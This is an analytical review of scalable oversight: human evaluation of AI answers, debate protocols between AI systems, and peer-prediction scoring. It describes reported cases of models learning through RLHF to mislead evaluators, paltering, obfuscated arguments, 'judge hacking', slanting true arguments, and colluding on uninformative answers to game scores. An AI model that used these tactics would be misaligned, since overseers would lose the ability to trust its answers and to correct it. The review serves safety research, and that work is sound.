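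People also fail to infer what the absence of good news implies. In an experiment on college admissions, a score from 0 to 99 decides where an applicant gets in. College A pays $10 and takes scores of 50 and above, college B pays $5 and takes 45 and above, and college C pays $2.50 and takes everyone. About half the participants used their two applications on A and B. The application to B matters only if A rejects the applicant, and only 5 of the 50 scores that A rejects are high enough for B. When participants saw the same odds as plain lotteries, they preferred the lottery equivalent to applying to A and C.

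This review has less evidence on deliberate withholding. Niederle and Vespa cite experiments by Enke and by Araujo, Wang and Wilson in which people had trouble with information that was selected and so was not a fair sample. An answer that quotes the accounts only when they support it gives the evaluator this kind of information.

### People judging AI answers

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how well people judge a language model that they know is usually but not always right. The questions had two possible answers and covered law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. The model answered three quarters of them correctly.

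| Participants | What they had to work with | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 192 online workers, 4 questions each | a conversation with the model | 69% |
| | the same, after reading the model's arguments for both answers | 73% |
| 106 freelancers, 48 questions each | the model's answer and about 20 minutes of web research | 74% |
| | the same, plus research questions written by the model | 73% |
| 10 people in a separate comparison group | web research without AI | 73% |

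The 192 participants in the first study were split between the first two conditions, and the 106 in the second study between the next two. The added help made no significant difference overall in either study, and no group did better than it would have by always accepting the model's answer.

In an exploratory analysis, reading arguments for both sides did improve accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. This fits the voting experiment, since the second argument shows the reader what the model would have said for the opposite answer, which she would otherwise have to imagine.

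In 72 conversations, participants gave the right answer even though the model had got the question wrong beforehand. In 40 of these, they got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. In another 20, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that deceives competently.

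In the second study, participants became more confident in the model's answer after doing their own research. Their confidence rose even when the answer was wrong, though by less. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. The effect persisted when participants could earn $15 for each correct answer.

The research questions in that study broke one large judgement into several direct checks, such as looking up a Lojban word. They may have failed because they were poor questions, since experts thought only about 40 percent of them would lead a non-expert to something useful. Direct checks are simple only after someone has picked the claim that matters.

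These results don't prove that contingent reasoning was the missing skill. Participants in the first study got 55 percent of the questions right on their own, so it was sensible for them to favor the answers of a model that got 75 percent. Individual ability also matters. Two of the ten people who worked without AI scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than all 106 freelancers, and two others scored 50 and 58 percent.

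An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues gave more hopeful results, as people working with a model did better than either alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. People may have done well simply by answering what they knew and deferring to the model on the rest, an advantage that shrinks as models learn more.

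### What experience and training change

Evaluators might learn from experience whom to trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five questions with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. They later trusted the model 67 percent of the time if it had always been right, and 21 percent of the time if it had always been wrong.

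Without this feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded people 48 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the one that was always right. Jones and colleagues conclude that the models' track records made no difference here. This is a problem for oversight, where developers often ask people to judge because nobody has the correct answer.

These models argued as instructed, but training on human ratings can also teach a model to mislead. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provided early evidence. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a reward that stands in for human approval. With an imperfect reward, models learned to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering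 task, these models' explanations were often unconvincing, so evaluators marked themselves as unsure.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar conflict in newer experiments. After RLHF, more than 80 percent of a model's replies received the top rating, but the model also used more of all four kinds of misleading language the study measured. One of these is paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. An evaluator who checked such an answer claim by claim would find no false statements. The study measured ratings and wording, so it doesn't show how many readers were misled.

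People who evaluate the work of AI agents, such as code, face the same difficulty with tests. A passing test is good evidence only if a faulty program would have failed it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents whose work contained a hidden defect. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which people took a fluent style or the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, and experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

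Other studies suggest that smaller tasks can help. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) looked at decisions that courts make when one side doesn't respond to a lawsuit. Reviewers assessed each legal requirement with an AI assistant and caught most of its mistakes. They generally did better than the assistant alone or reviewers without it.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that showing people a model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17 points on questions the model got right. On questions it got wrong, the gain was 5 points and not statistically significant. People who answered smaller sub-questions without seeing the model's answers showed no such imbalance. But on the questions the model got right, they scored 25 points lower than those who saw its answers, or about 8 points below the baseline. Hiding the model's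 answers kept people from relying on it too much, but also withheld its good advice.

### Correcting for what the evaluator believed

A developer could also accept the evaluator's mistakes and interpret her ratings differently. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling what the evaluator believes the system did and treating her rating as a judgement of that believed behaviour. When the simulated robotic hand only looked as if it was grasping an object, a developer could still correctly infer from the evaluator's approval that she wanted it to grasp the object.

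Lang and Forré represent a belief as a list of features with different strengths. Suppose two features of an answer matter to the evaluator. She values clear writing at 1 and a false citation at −3, and her rating is the sum of the values of the features she believes are present. The developer wants to infer these values from her ratings.

| Answer | Actual features | Features she believes it has | Her rating | Corrected score |
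|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | clear writing | clear writing | 1 | 1 |
| Second | clear writing, false citation | clear writing | 1 | −2 |
| Third | clear writing, false citation | clear writing, false citation | −2 | −2 |

If the developer matches the ratings with the answers' actual features, clear answers with a false citation get −0.5 on average, so a false citation seems to lower the rating by only 1.5 points. If she matches them with the evaluator's beliefs, she can tell from the first and third answers that it lowers the rating by 3. She can then reduce the second answer's score to −2.

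The correction fails if the evaluator never notices a false citation. Without the third answer, her ratings fit any value for false citations, from harmless to disastrous. Lang and Forré give a similar example in which a vulnerability in computer code goes undetected. The ratings are enough only if all sets of values that fit them lead to the same judgment of how good each answer is. Lang and Forré call this condition completeness.

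The method also assumes that the developer knows what the evaluator believed about each answer and how her beliefs turn into ratings. To correct the second answer's score, the developer must also know that its citation is false, which the evaluator missed. Beliefs may be hard to model, since the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study became more confident in wrong answers while checking them.

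Lang and Forré show that the belief model need not be exact if it can represent all the values and ratings that the true model allows. But a broader model may leave more values to infer, so the developer may need more varied ratings. The proposal is theoretical, and they present its practical use as a goal.

### Simple for the system or simple for the evaluator

A rule that is simple for the AI system can still be hard for the evaluator. In the earlier example, full credit for abstaining makes "I don't know" an obvious choice for a system that doesn't know the answer. But if the system gives a persuasive answer anyway, the evaluator still has to ask what a bluffing system would have written.

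The reverse is also possible. Suppose the evaluator picks one claim at random from an answer and judges it directly by looking it up in a reliable source. The answer scores 1 if that claim is true and 0 if it is false, plus 0.05 for every claim in the answer.

The system has a harder decision. Suppose it has nine true claims and could add a false one. Leaving it out scores 1.45 for certain. Adding it scores 1.5 if the evaluator picks a true claim, which happens nine times in ten, and 0.5 if she picks the false one. Neither choice is obviously dominant. The system has to average over the draws to see that adding the false claim scores 1.40 on average, which is less than 1.45.

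A capable system can probably do this calculation more reliably than a person can reason about a missing quotation. A developer with a strong system and a bounded evaluator therefore has some reason to prefer the second kind of rule. But the random check covers only what the answer contains. If the system leaves out last year's loss and makes nine true claims about earlier profits, every check will succeed and the answer will still mislead the evaluator.

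## Debate between AI systems before a human judge

In a debate, one AI system defends an answer, another attacks it, and a human judge decides who wins. If the developer rewarded the second system for finding faults, it might point out, for example, that the answer leaves out last year's loss. The defender splits its claim into smaller claims, and the critic disputes one of them. They repeat this until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to check directly.

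*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this game and illustrated it by counting prime numbers. Suppose the defender states how many primes there are up to about a million and how many of them are in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the critic picks one that is wrong. The defender then splits that half in the same way. After twenty rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

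The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues prove that if both sides play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory and unlimited time. The result assumes a critic who can always find the flaw in a false argument.

### Flaws that nobody can find

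Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this assumption had failed in tests with human debaters. A dishonest debater could often construct what researchers call an obfuscated argument, one with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. In their simplest example, a debater argues that a huge number has no prime factors by claiming that there are none below some value X and none above it. A quick test shows that the number does have factors, so one of the two claims is false. The critic would have to find a factor to know which, and that may be practically impossible.

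*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoided the problem by having the debaters write out the whole argument, which gives up much of the saving. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) went back to splitting claims, but had the critic estimate the probability that each sub-claim is true instead of finding the false one. The defender then has to pick a sub-claim whose probability is too high or too low. If one of 100 sub-claims is false and neither side knows which, the critic can give each a 99 percent chance of being true. The defender will almost certainly pick a true one, where the critic is off by only one percentage point, and gain very little.

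The critic can also defeat an honest argument in this way if the argument depends on many steps that must all be right. The defender therefore needs a stable argument, in which small errors in the parts are unlikely to overturn the conclusion. The original definition of stability led to an error in the main theorem, which a revised version has corrected. The three researchers who found and fixed the error then wrote a new protocol with Brown-Cohen.

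### Sampling the evidence

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the critic's probabilities with random sampling. (Jiawei Li is a different person from Shengwu Li and Jiangtao Li.) In its example, an AI system has written a social science paper that relies on a statistical assumption. Everyone agrees beforehand that the assumption is justified if most existing papers on the subject are correct and support it. One run of the protocol goes as follows.

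1. The defender answers the question, here by saying that the assumption is justified.
2. It splits its claim into sub-claims, one for each paper, and says which are true. If these answers don't lead to its claim under the agreed rule, it loses.
3. The critic calculates how easily errors in the answers could overturn the conclusion. If the argument is more sensitive than the rules allow, the defender loses.
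4. Otherwise the critic draws one sub-claim at random. The defender now has to defend its answer to that sub-claim, and they return to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of levels, the judge checks the sub-claim that is left. The defender wins if its answer is right, and the critic wins if it is wrong.

Suppose there are 99 papers and the defender says that 66 of them support the assumption. If most of the papers don't support it, at most 49 do, so the defender is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A critic who knows nothing about the papers and picks one of the 66 at random has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 1 in 4, of finding a false claim. If the defender says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single false claim could decide the majority, and the critic's minimum chance falls to 1 in 50.

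Li and colleagues measure this with fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the study of how many questions an algorithm has to ask. A set of sub-claims is a sensitive block if reversing the defender's answers to all of them would change the conclusion. Give each sub-claim *i* a weight *t*ᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity *ρ* is the smallest possible total weight:

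*ρ* = min Σ *t*ᵢ, subject to Σ *t*ᵢ ≥ 1 within every sensitive block.

When the defender claims 66 of 99 papers, every sensitive block contains at least 17 of those 66, so a weight of 1/17 on each is enough, and *ρ* is 66/17, or about 3.9. If a conclusion needed all 99 papers to be right, each paper would be a sensitive block by itself, and *ρ* would be 99.

The critic draws sub-claim *i* with probability *t*ᵢ/*ρ*. If the defender's claim is false, its wrong answers form a sensitive block, because correcting them would change the conclusion. Their weights *t*ᵢ sum to at least 1, so the critic draws one of them with probability at least 1/*ρ*. The defender must then defend another false claim, and the same reasoning applies at the next level. After *d* levels, a defender who started with a false claim loses with probability at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ.

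### How many human judgments this takes

Suppose the rules allow a sensitivity of up to 4 and the debate has three levels. A false claim then loses each run with a probability of at least 1/4³ = 1/64. If one loss is enough to reject it, its chance of surviving *n* runs is at most (63/64)ⁿ, which falls below 1 in 1,000 after 439 runs. Each run takes one human judgment, so this takes 439 judgments, whereas the full argument has 99³ = 970,299 final pieces if every claim splits into 99 others.

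The saving depends on how one-sided the evidence is. The table assumes three levels with the same split at each.

| Papers the defender claims, out of 99 | Sensitivity | Minimum chance of catching a false claim, per run | Runs needed to miss it less than 1 time in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 2.0 | 1 in 8 | 51 |
| 66 | 3.9 | 1 in 59 | 401 |
| 55 | 9.2 | 1 in 770 | about 5,300 |
| 50 | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | about 863,000 |

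When the majority is as narrow as possible, sampling takes almost as many judgments as checking everything. Mathematical proofs are even harder to check by sampling, since one wrong step can invalidate the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and use debate for the rest.

A better protocol can't reduce these numbers by much. Li and colleagues prove that if there are *d* levels and every split has a sensitivity of at least *ρ*, any procedure with an error probability of *ε* needs at least (1 − 2*ε*)*ρ*ᵈ human judgments. This holds even if the critic is honest and can see the whole argument, as long as the final questions are all different. With a sensitivity of 4 and an error probability of 1 in 1,000, the minimum is 64 judgments for three levels and more than a million for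 ten.

The proof treats human judgment as a black box, so the procedure can use the judge's verdicts but not knowledge of how the judge reaches them. For some problems in computer science, using what is inside the box allows much stronger protocols. Li and colleagues doubt that this would work with people, because it would require something like reading the code of human judgment. A developer who can't obtain enough judgments therefore has to look for arguments that are less sensitive or have fewer levels. She could also train a model to predict the judge's verdicts, as Irving and colleagues propose, but the result would then depend on how well the model predicts them.

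### In what sense honesty is dominant

Li and colleagues call honesty a dominant strategy for both sides. A defender with a correct answer can win by honestly splitting every claim, whatever the critic does. If the answer is wrong, the critic can win with high probability over many runs by following the sampling rule, whatever the defender does.

Prover-estimator debate has only a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then chooses the best reply. For every dishonest defender, some critic beats it on average, but different defenders may require different critics. Rock-paper-scissors has the same structure, since a player who sees the other's move first can always win, but no single move wins against everything.

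The critic in prover-estimator debate has to be the follower because the proof constructs the critic's probabilities for a particular defender. The construction starts with equal probabilities and corrects them whenever the defender could distinguish them from the truth. Each correction uses the true answers, so nobody could carry out the construction in practice. The proof shows only that a suitable critic exists and isn't too large, and training would still have to find it. The bound on the critic's size also grows with 2³ᵠ, where *q* is the number of sub-claims per split, so it is of little use for 99 papers. With the sampling rule, the critic needs to know only the defender's answers and argument structure.

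Prover-estimator debate gives the defender a reason to be right on most questions, while the sampling protocol gives a guarantee for each question. Li and colleagues also say that training towards dominant strategies is more stable than training towards a Stackelberg equilibrium, but their paper contains no training experiment.

The theorem guarantees the critic's sampling rule a minimum chance of success, which is above 99.9 percent after 439 runs, so no other strategy can do more than 0.1 percentage points better. But the rule isn't quite a dominant strategy in the economists' sense. If a defender always lies about the same 17 papers, a critic that goes straight to one of them is certain to win that round, whereas sampling finds a lie only about a quarter of the time.

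### The two stricter tests

Li and colleagues don't compare their protocol with the OSP or SOSP standard, so this comparison is the report's own, based on the definitions. It assumes that each side cares only about winning, the judge is always right about the final piece, and the defender can find an honest argument that the rules accept.

| Strategy | Test | Worst result of the strategy | Best result of a deviation | Passes? |
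|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest defence | OSP | wins | wins | yes |
| Honest defence | SOSP | loses | wins | no |
| Honest criticism of a false claim | OSP | loses | wins | no |

Honest defence is obviously dominant because it always wins, and no deviation can do better. It may still be hard for the defender to find, like a forced win in chess, because it requires a stable argument and the right answer to every sub-claim.

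Answering correctly isn't strongly obviously dominant, because strong obvious strategy-proofness (SOSP) takes into account the defender's own possible later mistakes. A defender that answers the question correctly can still lose by giving a wrong answer about a paper two levels down, while one that starts with a false answer may win if the critic happens to draw true sub-claims. In a three-level debate, the defender makes three more moves after its first answer and has to rely on getting them all right. In Pycia and Troyan's terms, its planning horizon must cover all three.

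A one-level debate, in which the defender submits its answer and its sub-claims together, would meet the SOSP standard. But the judge would have to assess a whole paper instead of a small part of one. Each extra level makes her task easier and requires the defender to plan one more move.

The honest critic fails the OSP test because it may draw only true sub-claims in every run, while a critic that ignored the sampling rule might find a lie immediately. More runs make it less likely that every draw is true, but the test doesn't depend on probabilities. This failure may matter little in practice, because the critic only calculates weights and draws at random, so the developer could use an ordinary program instead of an AI system. The defender would then be the only player, facing something like a random audit.

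Honesty is no longer a dominant strategy when the evidence is too evenly split. Suppose that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, so the defender's claim is true. If the defender reports 50, it loses at once because the argument is too sensitive. If it claims 66, it is lying about 16 papers but still wins 50 out of 66 runs of a one-level debate. Unless the defender can find another line of argument, it does better by exaggerating.

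### When the judge is wrong about the final piece

These guarantees all assume that the judge evaluates the final piece correctly. If there is any chance that she rejects a true claim, honest defence can lose and is no longer obviously dominant.

Repeated runs make this worse when one loss is enough to reject the defender's claim. If the judge wrongly rejects true claims 1 percent of the time, independently in each run, an honest defender has only a 1.2 percent chance of winning all 439 runs. Even with an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance is 64 percent.

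A defender that averages over the judge's mistakes still has a reason to be honest in a single run. Let *e* be the share of true claims she rejects, *m* the share of false claims she accepts, and *s* the chance that a dishonest defender ends up with a false final claim. An honest defender loses with probability *e*. A dishonest one loses with probability

*s*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *s*)*e* = *e* + *s*(1 − *m* − *e*).

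This is larger than *e* whenever *m* + *e* is below 1, that is, whenever the judge rejects false claims more often than true ones. But the difference can be small. With *s* = 1/64 and 1 percent errors of both kinds, an honest defender loses 1 percent of runs and a dishonest one about 2.5 percent. The developer could tell them apart by counting losses over many runs instead of rejecting the claim after the first loss. About 3,000 runs would keep the chance of mistaking either defender for the other below 1 in 1,000.

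More runs don't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time. A defender that knows which false claims she tends to believe can build its argument on those. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls exploiting a judge's biases "judge hacking". Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human error as an open problem. The final pieces may also demand a lot of a judge. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, she often had to be at least 99 percent confident about a final piece to favour the honest side, a requirement they considered probably unreasonable.

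### Choosing which truths to tell

Even with a perfect judge, an honest defender can choose which true arguments to present. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The defender can prove that it is, using evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance was to blame. The judge reaches the correct verdict but may also come to believe the claim about maintenance, which the debate never tested.

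Holland and colleagues analyse a version of doubly-efficient debate in which the defender reports a probability at each step. The critic estimates the same probability from random samples and can object if the two numbers are too far apart. These estimates are never exact, so small deviations go unpunished, and a defender could report slightly high numbers throughout if neglect caused the damage and slightly low ones if it didn't. The information this reveals about the cause grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift, until little is left to reveal. The defender's chance of winning hardly changes as long as the shift is below 1/(16*d*), where *d* is now a number that depends on how sensitive the computation is.

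As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the critic also object to the average deviation over the last *W* steps, which exposes persistent shifts of 1/(*d*√*W*) or more. Against such a critic, a defender with a true claim wins at least 60 percent of the time if it reports honestly and at most 1 time in 150 if it shifts its numbers by that much. This guarantee covers the shifts that were previously safe only if the window is longer than 256 steps, and a longer window gives the verifier more work. They measure what the transcript reveals, not whether a person would notice it or be misled.

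The sampling protocol seems to leave the defender a similar choice, although Holland and colleagues don't analyse it. Every truthful argument that is stable enough is certain to win, so the score gives the defender no reason to prefer a balanced argument over a slanted one. The critic can't object to an omission, since it tests only the sub-claims the defender lists. If last year's loss matters, the agreed rule has to require the defender to mention it.

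### Experiments with weak judges

In the first experiment on debate, the judge could see only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Irving and colleagues reported that debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent when it saw six pixels. Later studies mostly used language models and compared debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for an answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes experiments in which judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. But *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that most positive findings come from settings where the judge can't see the reference material. So debate may help mainly because the debaters quote that material.

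Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed both advantages in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Their judges could see the whole problem and the proposed answer, and the debaters argued only for their own conclusions. A stronger model wrote an answer and defended it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test, all with answers that a program can check.

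The table shows how much debate improved the judge's labels compared with consultancy. The measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The last two columns show how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the answer themselves.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1, in points | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
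|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that the judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. This matters for training because approving a wrong answer rewards the model for it. The critic often gave the judge something it could check directly, such as an input on which the program failed. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing correct answers, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections instead of checking them.

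Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge and the judge verifies what the critic says. Since both conditions held in the same three pairings and failed in the other two, the experiment can't show which one matters more. The gain also depends on the prompt. With simpler instructions for the judge, it fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points in the first pairing.

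Further rounds of argument made almost no difference. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict 94 to 99 percent of the time as judges who saw the full debate. For labelling answers, a single independent critique therefore did as well as a debate, with less work. This isn't evidence against protocols that split claims into smaller ones, because the judge here always ruled on the whole answer. The experiment didn't train a model on the labels.

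None of these judges was human, and people may respond differently to debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports such a difference in its title. This suggests that experiments with weak AI judges may underestimate how much debate helps people.

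## Oversight schemes that are not simple

In a sampling debate, honest defence is an obvious choice as long as the judge can check the final piece correctly. An evaluator who can check nothing cannot make honesty obviously best for a system that gains by lying. She may still be able to make it hard for the system to find a lie that succeeds, or use AI systems to constrain each other.

### Rules that a liar cannot solve

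*A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2012) studies a listener who cannot verify anything a speaker tells her. The speaker wants her to grant a request whatever the truth is, but she wants to grant it only to some speakers. She announces a set of rules, called a codex, and commits to granting the request of any speaker whose answers break none of them. Each rule has the form "if your answers to these questions are such and such, your answer to that question must be so and so".

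A fully rational speaker would give whatever answers satisfy the codex. Glazer and Rubinstein assume a more limited speaker, who starts from the truth.

1. He checks whether his true answers satisfy the rules. If they do, he gives them.
2. If they don't, he finds a rule that they break, changes the answer that the rule objects to, and checks again. He can obey several broken rules at once if the changes don't affect the conditions of those rules. If the new answers fail too, he goes back to the truth and tries another broken rule.
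3. If nothing works, he tells the truth.

Suppose an employer wants people with the same attitude to three hypothetical scenarios, so she accepts three yeses or three noes. Ben's true answers are yes, no, no. The employer could write her rules in three ways that accept the same answers.

| Rules | Where they lead Ben | Inconsistent speakers who get through |
|---|---|---|
| The second and third answers must match the first | yes, yes, yes (accepted) | 6 of 6 |
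| The second must match the first, and the third must match the second | yes, yes, no (rejected) | 4 of 6 |
| Going round the scenarios in a circle, if two neighbouring answers differ, the next answer must match the later of the two | yes, yes, no (rejected) | 0 of 6 |

Under the circular rules, Ben's third answer (no) differs from his first (yes), so his second must be yes. But yes, yes, no breaks another rule, which requires no, yes, no. Following the rules from there leads to no, yes, yes, then no, no, yes, then yes, no, yes, and finally back to his original yes, no, no. Glazer and Rubinstein call this a "circle of lies". Even a speaker who starts afresh from each new set of answers would go round it forever.

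They prove that a listener can accept all deserving speakers on their true answers, and nobody else, only when every undeserving set of answers lies on a circle of undeserving sets, or leads to one, through changes to one answer at a time. With three or more questions, she can always do this if she wants to accept fewer sets of answers than there are questions. But she can't single out speakers whose true answers contain exactly one yes out of three, essentially because any rule that rejects three noes also reveals which answer to change.

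Answering yes three times would get Ben the job under the circular rules, so honesty is not his best strategy. This strategy would even pass Li's test for obvious dominance, as the sudoku solution did, but the employer relies on it being hard to find.

Glazer and Rubinstein tested the idea online with people who had taken a course in game theory. Subjects answered three questions, about their bedtime, taste in cake and date of birth. They then imagined that they could enter a lottery by answering the same questions again without breaking any of six rules, and that nobody could check their answers. In the version with a circle of lies, 81 percent of subjects whose true answers satisfied the rules gave acceptable answers, compared with 34 percent of the others. Random answers would succeed 25 percent of the time.

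At these rates, the rules may not be worth using. Suppose a listener gains 1 by accepting a deserving speaker and loses 1 by accepting an undeserving one, and all eight sets of answers are equally likely. If speakers behave as the theory assumes, the circular rules give her 0.25 on average. At the rates in the experiment, they would give her −0.05, so she would do slightly better by rejecting everyone.

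### Contracts that are hard to read

A designer can also hide the benefit of lying by describing the mechanism in a complicated way. In *A Model of Complex Contracts*, Jakobsen (2020) studies an agent who can combine only a limited number of clauses at a time and who remembers only which outcomes remain possible for each action.

For example, suppose a contract offers two actions, X and Y, each with a good or a bad outcome. One clause guarantees that X and Y have the same outcome. Another guarantees that at least one of them has the good outcome. An agent who can combine the two clauses sees that both outcomes are good. An agent who uses one clause at a time can't rule out a bad outcome for either action. If he always assumes the worst, he will choose a safe alternative even if he prefers the good outcome.

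In Jakobsen (2018), a draft of the same paper, the designer can implement only trivial rules when the agent is fully rational, but many others when he isn't. The best complex contract works for every level of ability up to a threshold, so the designer doesn't need to know exactly how able the agent is. Above the threshold, she can implement only the trivial rules.

Some evidence suggests that complexity affects people in this way. In experiments reported in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality, and Effort Provision* (Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, 2025), workers overlooked some features of complex incentives and worked harder than a fully rational worker would have. The size of the effect depended partly on their cognitive ability.

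### When the liar reasons better than the evaluator

Both approaches work only against a liar who reasons less well than the rules demand. A liar who reasons slightly better can defeat them, as an example in *Complex Questionnaires* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2014) shows. An evaluator is looking for scholars who are interested in at least two of law, economics and history. If she asks about each field directly, an applicant can always lie successfully once he notices that everyone accepted without one interest has the other two.

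Instead, she asks whether the applicant knows three books, each of which appeals only to people interested in a particular pair of fields. A suitable scholar knows either one of the books or all three. A liar who can see only how one answer depends on one other finds no pattern, and succeeds half the time by guessing. A liar who can see how an answer depends on two others notices that any two answers determine the third, and always succeeds.

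An AI system would have little trouble with any of these puzzles, since a short program can try all eight combinations of three answers. A system in training may not need to reason at all, because training will reinforce any lie that passes the rules. The circle of lies works only on a speaker who starts from the truth and searches outwards, and training doesn't have to search that way.

If the system reasons better than the evaluator, complicated rules can leave her worse off than if she had asked nothing. She accepts every system, deserving or not, and their answers look equally good. With the payoffs above, the circular rules would give her −0.5. She also has to write the rules without leaving an easy way to pass, which is hard for someone with limited reasoning.

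In principle, the evaluator could choose rules that even a very capable system can't solve. Glazer and Rubinstein's earlier paper mentions a result by Kamien and Zemel, who related lying to the problem of finding values that satisfy a logical formula. No known method always solves that problem quickly. But a liar who has seen one accepted set of answers can copy it without solving the problem.

### Scoring AI systems against each other

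Peer prediction scores an answer by how much it helps to predict the answers of others, and it doesn't require the evaluator to outwit anyone. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts it from research on collecting honest answers from crowds.

1. The developer puts the same question to several AI systems, which answer separately.
2. She picks one system as the source and another as the target.
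3. A third model, called the expert, estimates how likely the target's answer was, first without the source's answer and then with it.
4. The source scores the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first. Its score is positive if its answer made the target's answer easier to predict.
5. The developer repeats this for every pair of systems and every expert, and adds up the scores.

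Nobody needs to know the right answer. For example, suppose models A and B each judge whether a proof is valid. Each is equally likely to conclude "valid" or "invalid", and they reach the same conclusion 80 percent of the time. The expert knows these figures, so it initially gives each of B's possible answers a probability of 50 percent. When it reads A's answer, it raises the probability that B gives the same answer to 80 percent.

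A scores ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 if B agrees and ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 if B disagrees. When B is honest, A scores an average of 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92 = 0.19 by reporting honestly and −0.64 by reporting the opposite of what it believes. The result changes if B isn't honest.

| A's average score if A | B is honest | B reverses its answers | B always says "valid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| is honest | 0.19 | −0.64 | −0.22 |
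| reverses its answers | −0.64 | 0.19 | −0.22 |
| always says "valid" | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.47 |

A's best choice is always to do what B does, so A has no dominant strategy, and honesty is best for A only if B is honest too.

Qiu and colleagues prove a weaker property than dominance. If all participants and experts have the same beliefs about how answers are related, everyone being honest is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning that none of them can expect to gain by being the only one to change strategy. No other equilibrium gives any of them a higher expected payoff. In the example, two models that reverse all their answers do exactly as well as two honest ones.

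In the theorem, the expert is also a player, scored on the accuracy of its predictions. If both models always say "valid", an expert that adapts will predict this with certainty, and the models will score zero. If the expert doesn't adapt, each model will score 0.47, more than twice what it earns by being honest. Two models trained against a fixed expert could therefore learn to give the same uninformative answer.

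A second theorem drops the assumption of shared beliefs but requires large, diverse groups of participants and experts. Suppose there are four possible answers, and that differences between participants' beliefs and the influence of one answer on another each change a probability by at most a factor of about 2.7. The theorem then requires about 1,500 participants and as many experts to ensure, with 95 percent probability, that nobody can gain more than 0.1 on average by being the only one to lie. Smaller groups may work, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

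### Peer prediction in practice

Qiu and colleagues' main training experiment used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which was instructed to deceive. The expert was a model with 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth the size of each copy. The questions came from a set of about 37,000 in 85 subjects, and the scoring did not use the correct answers. After training a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, they restored most of its lost accuracy by training it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores to answers with low ones. Training on the direct verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

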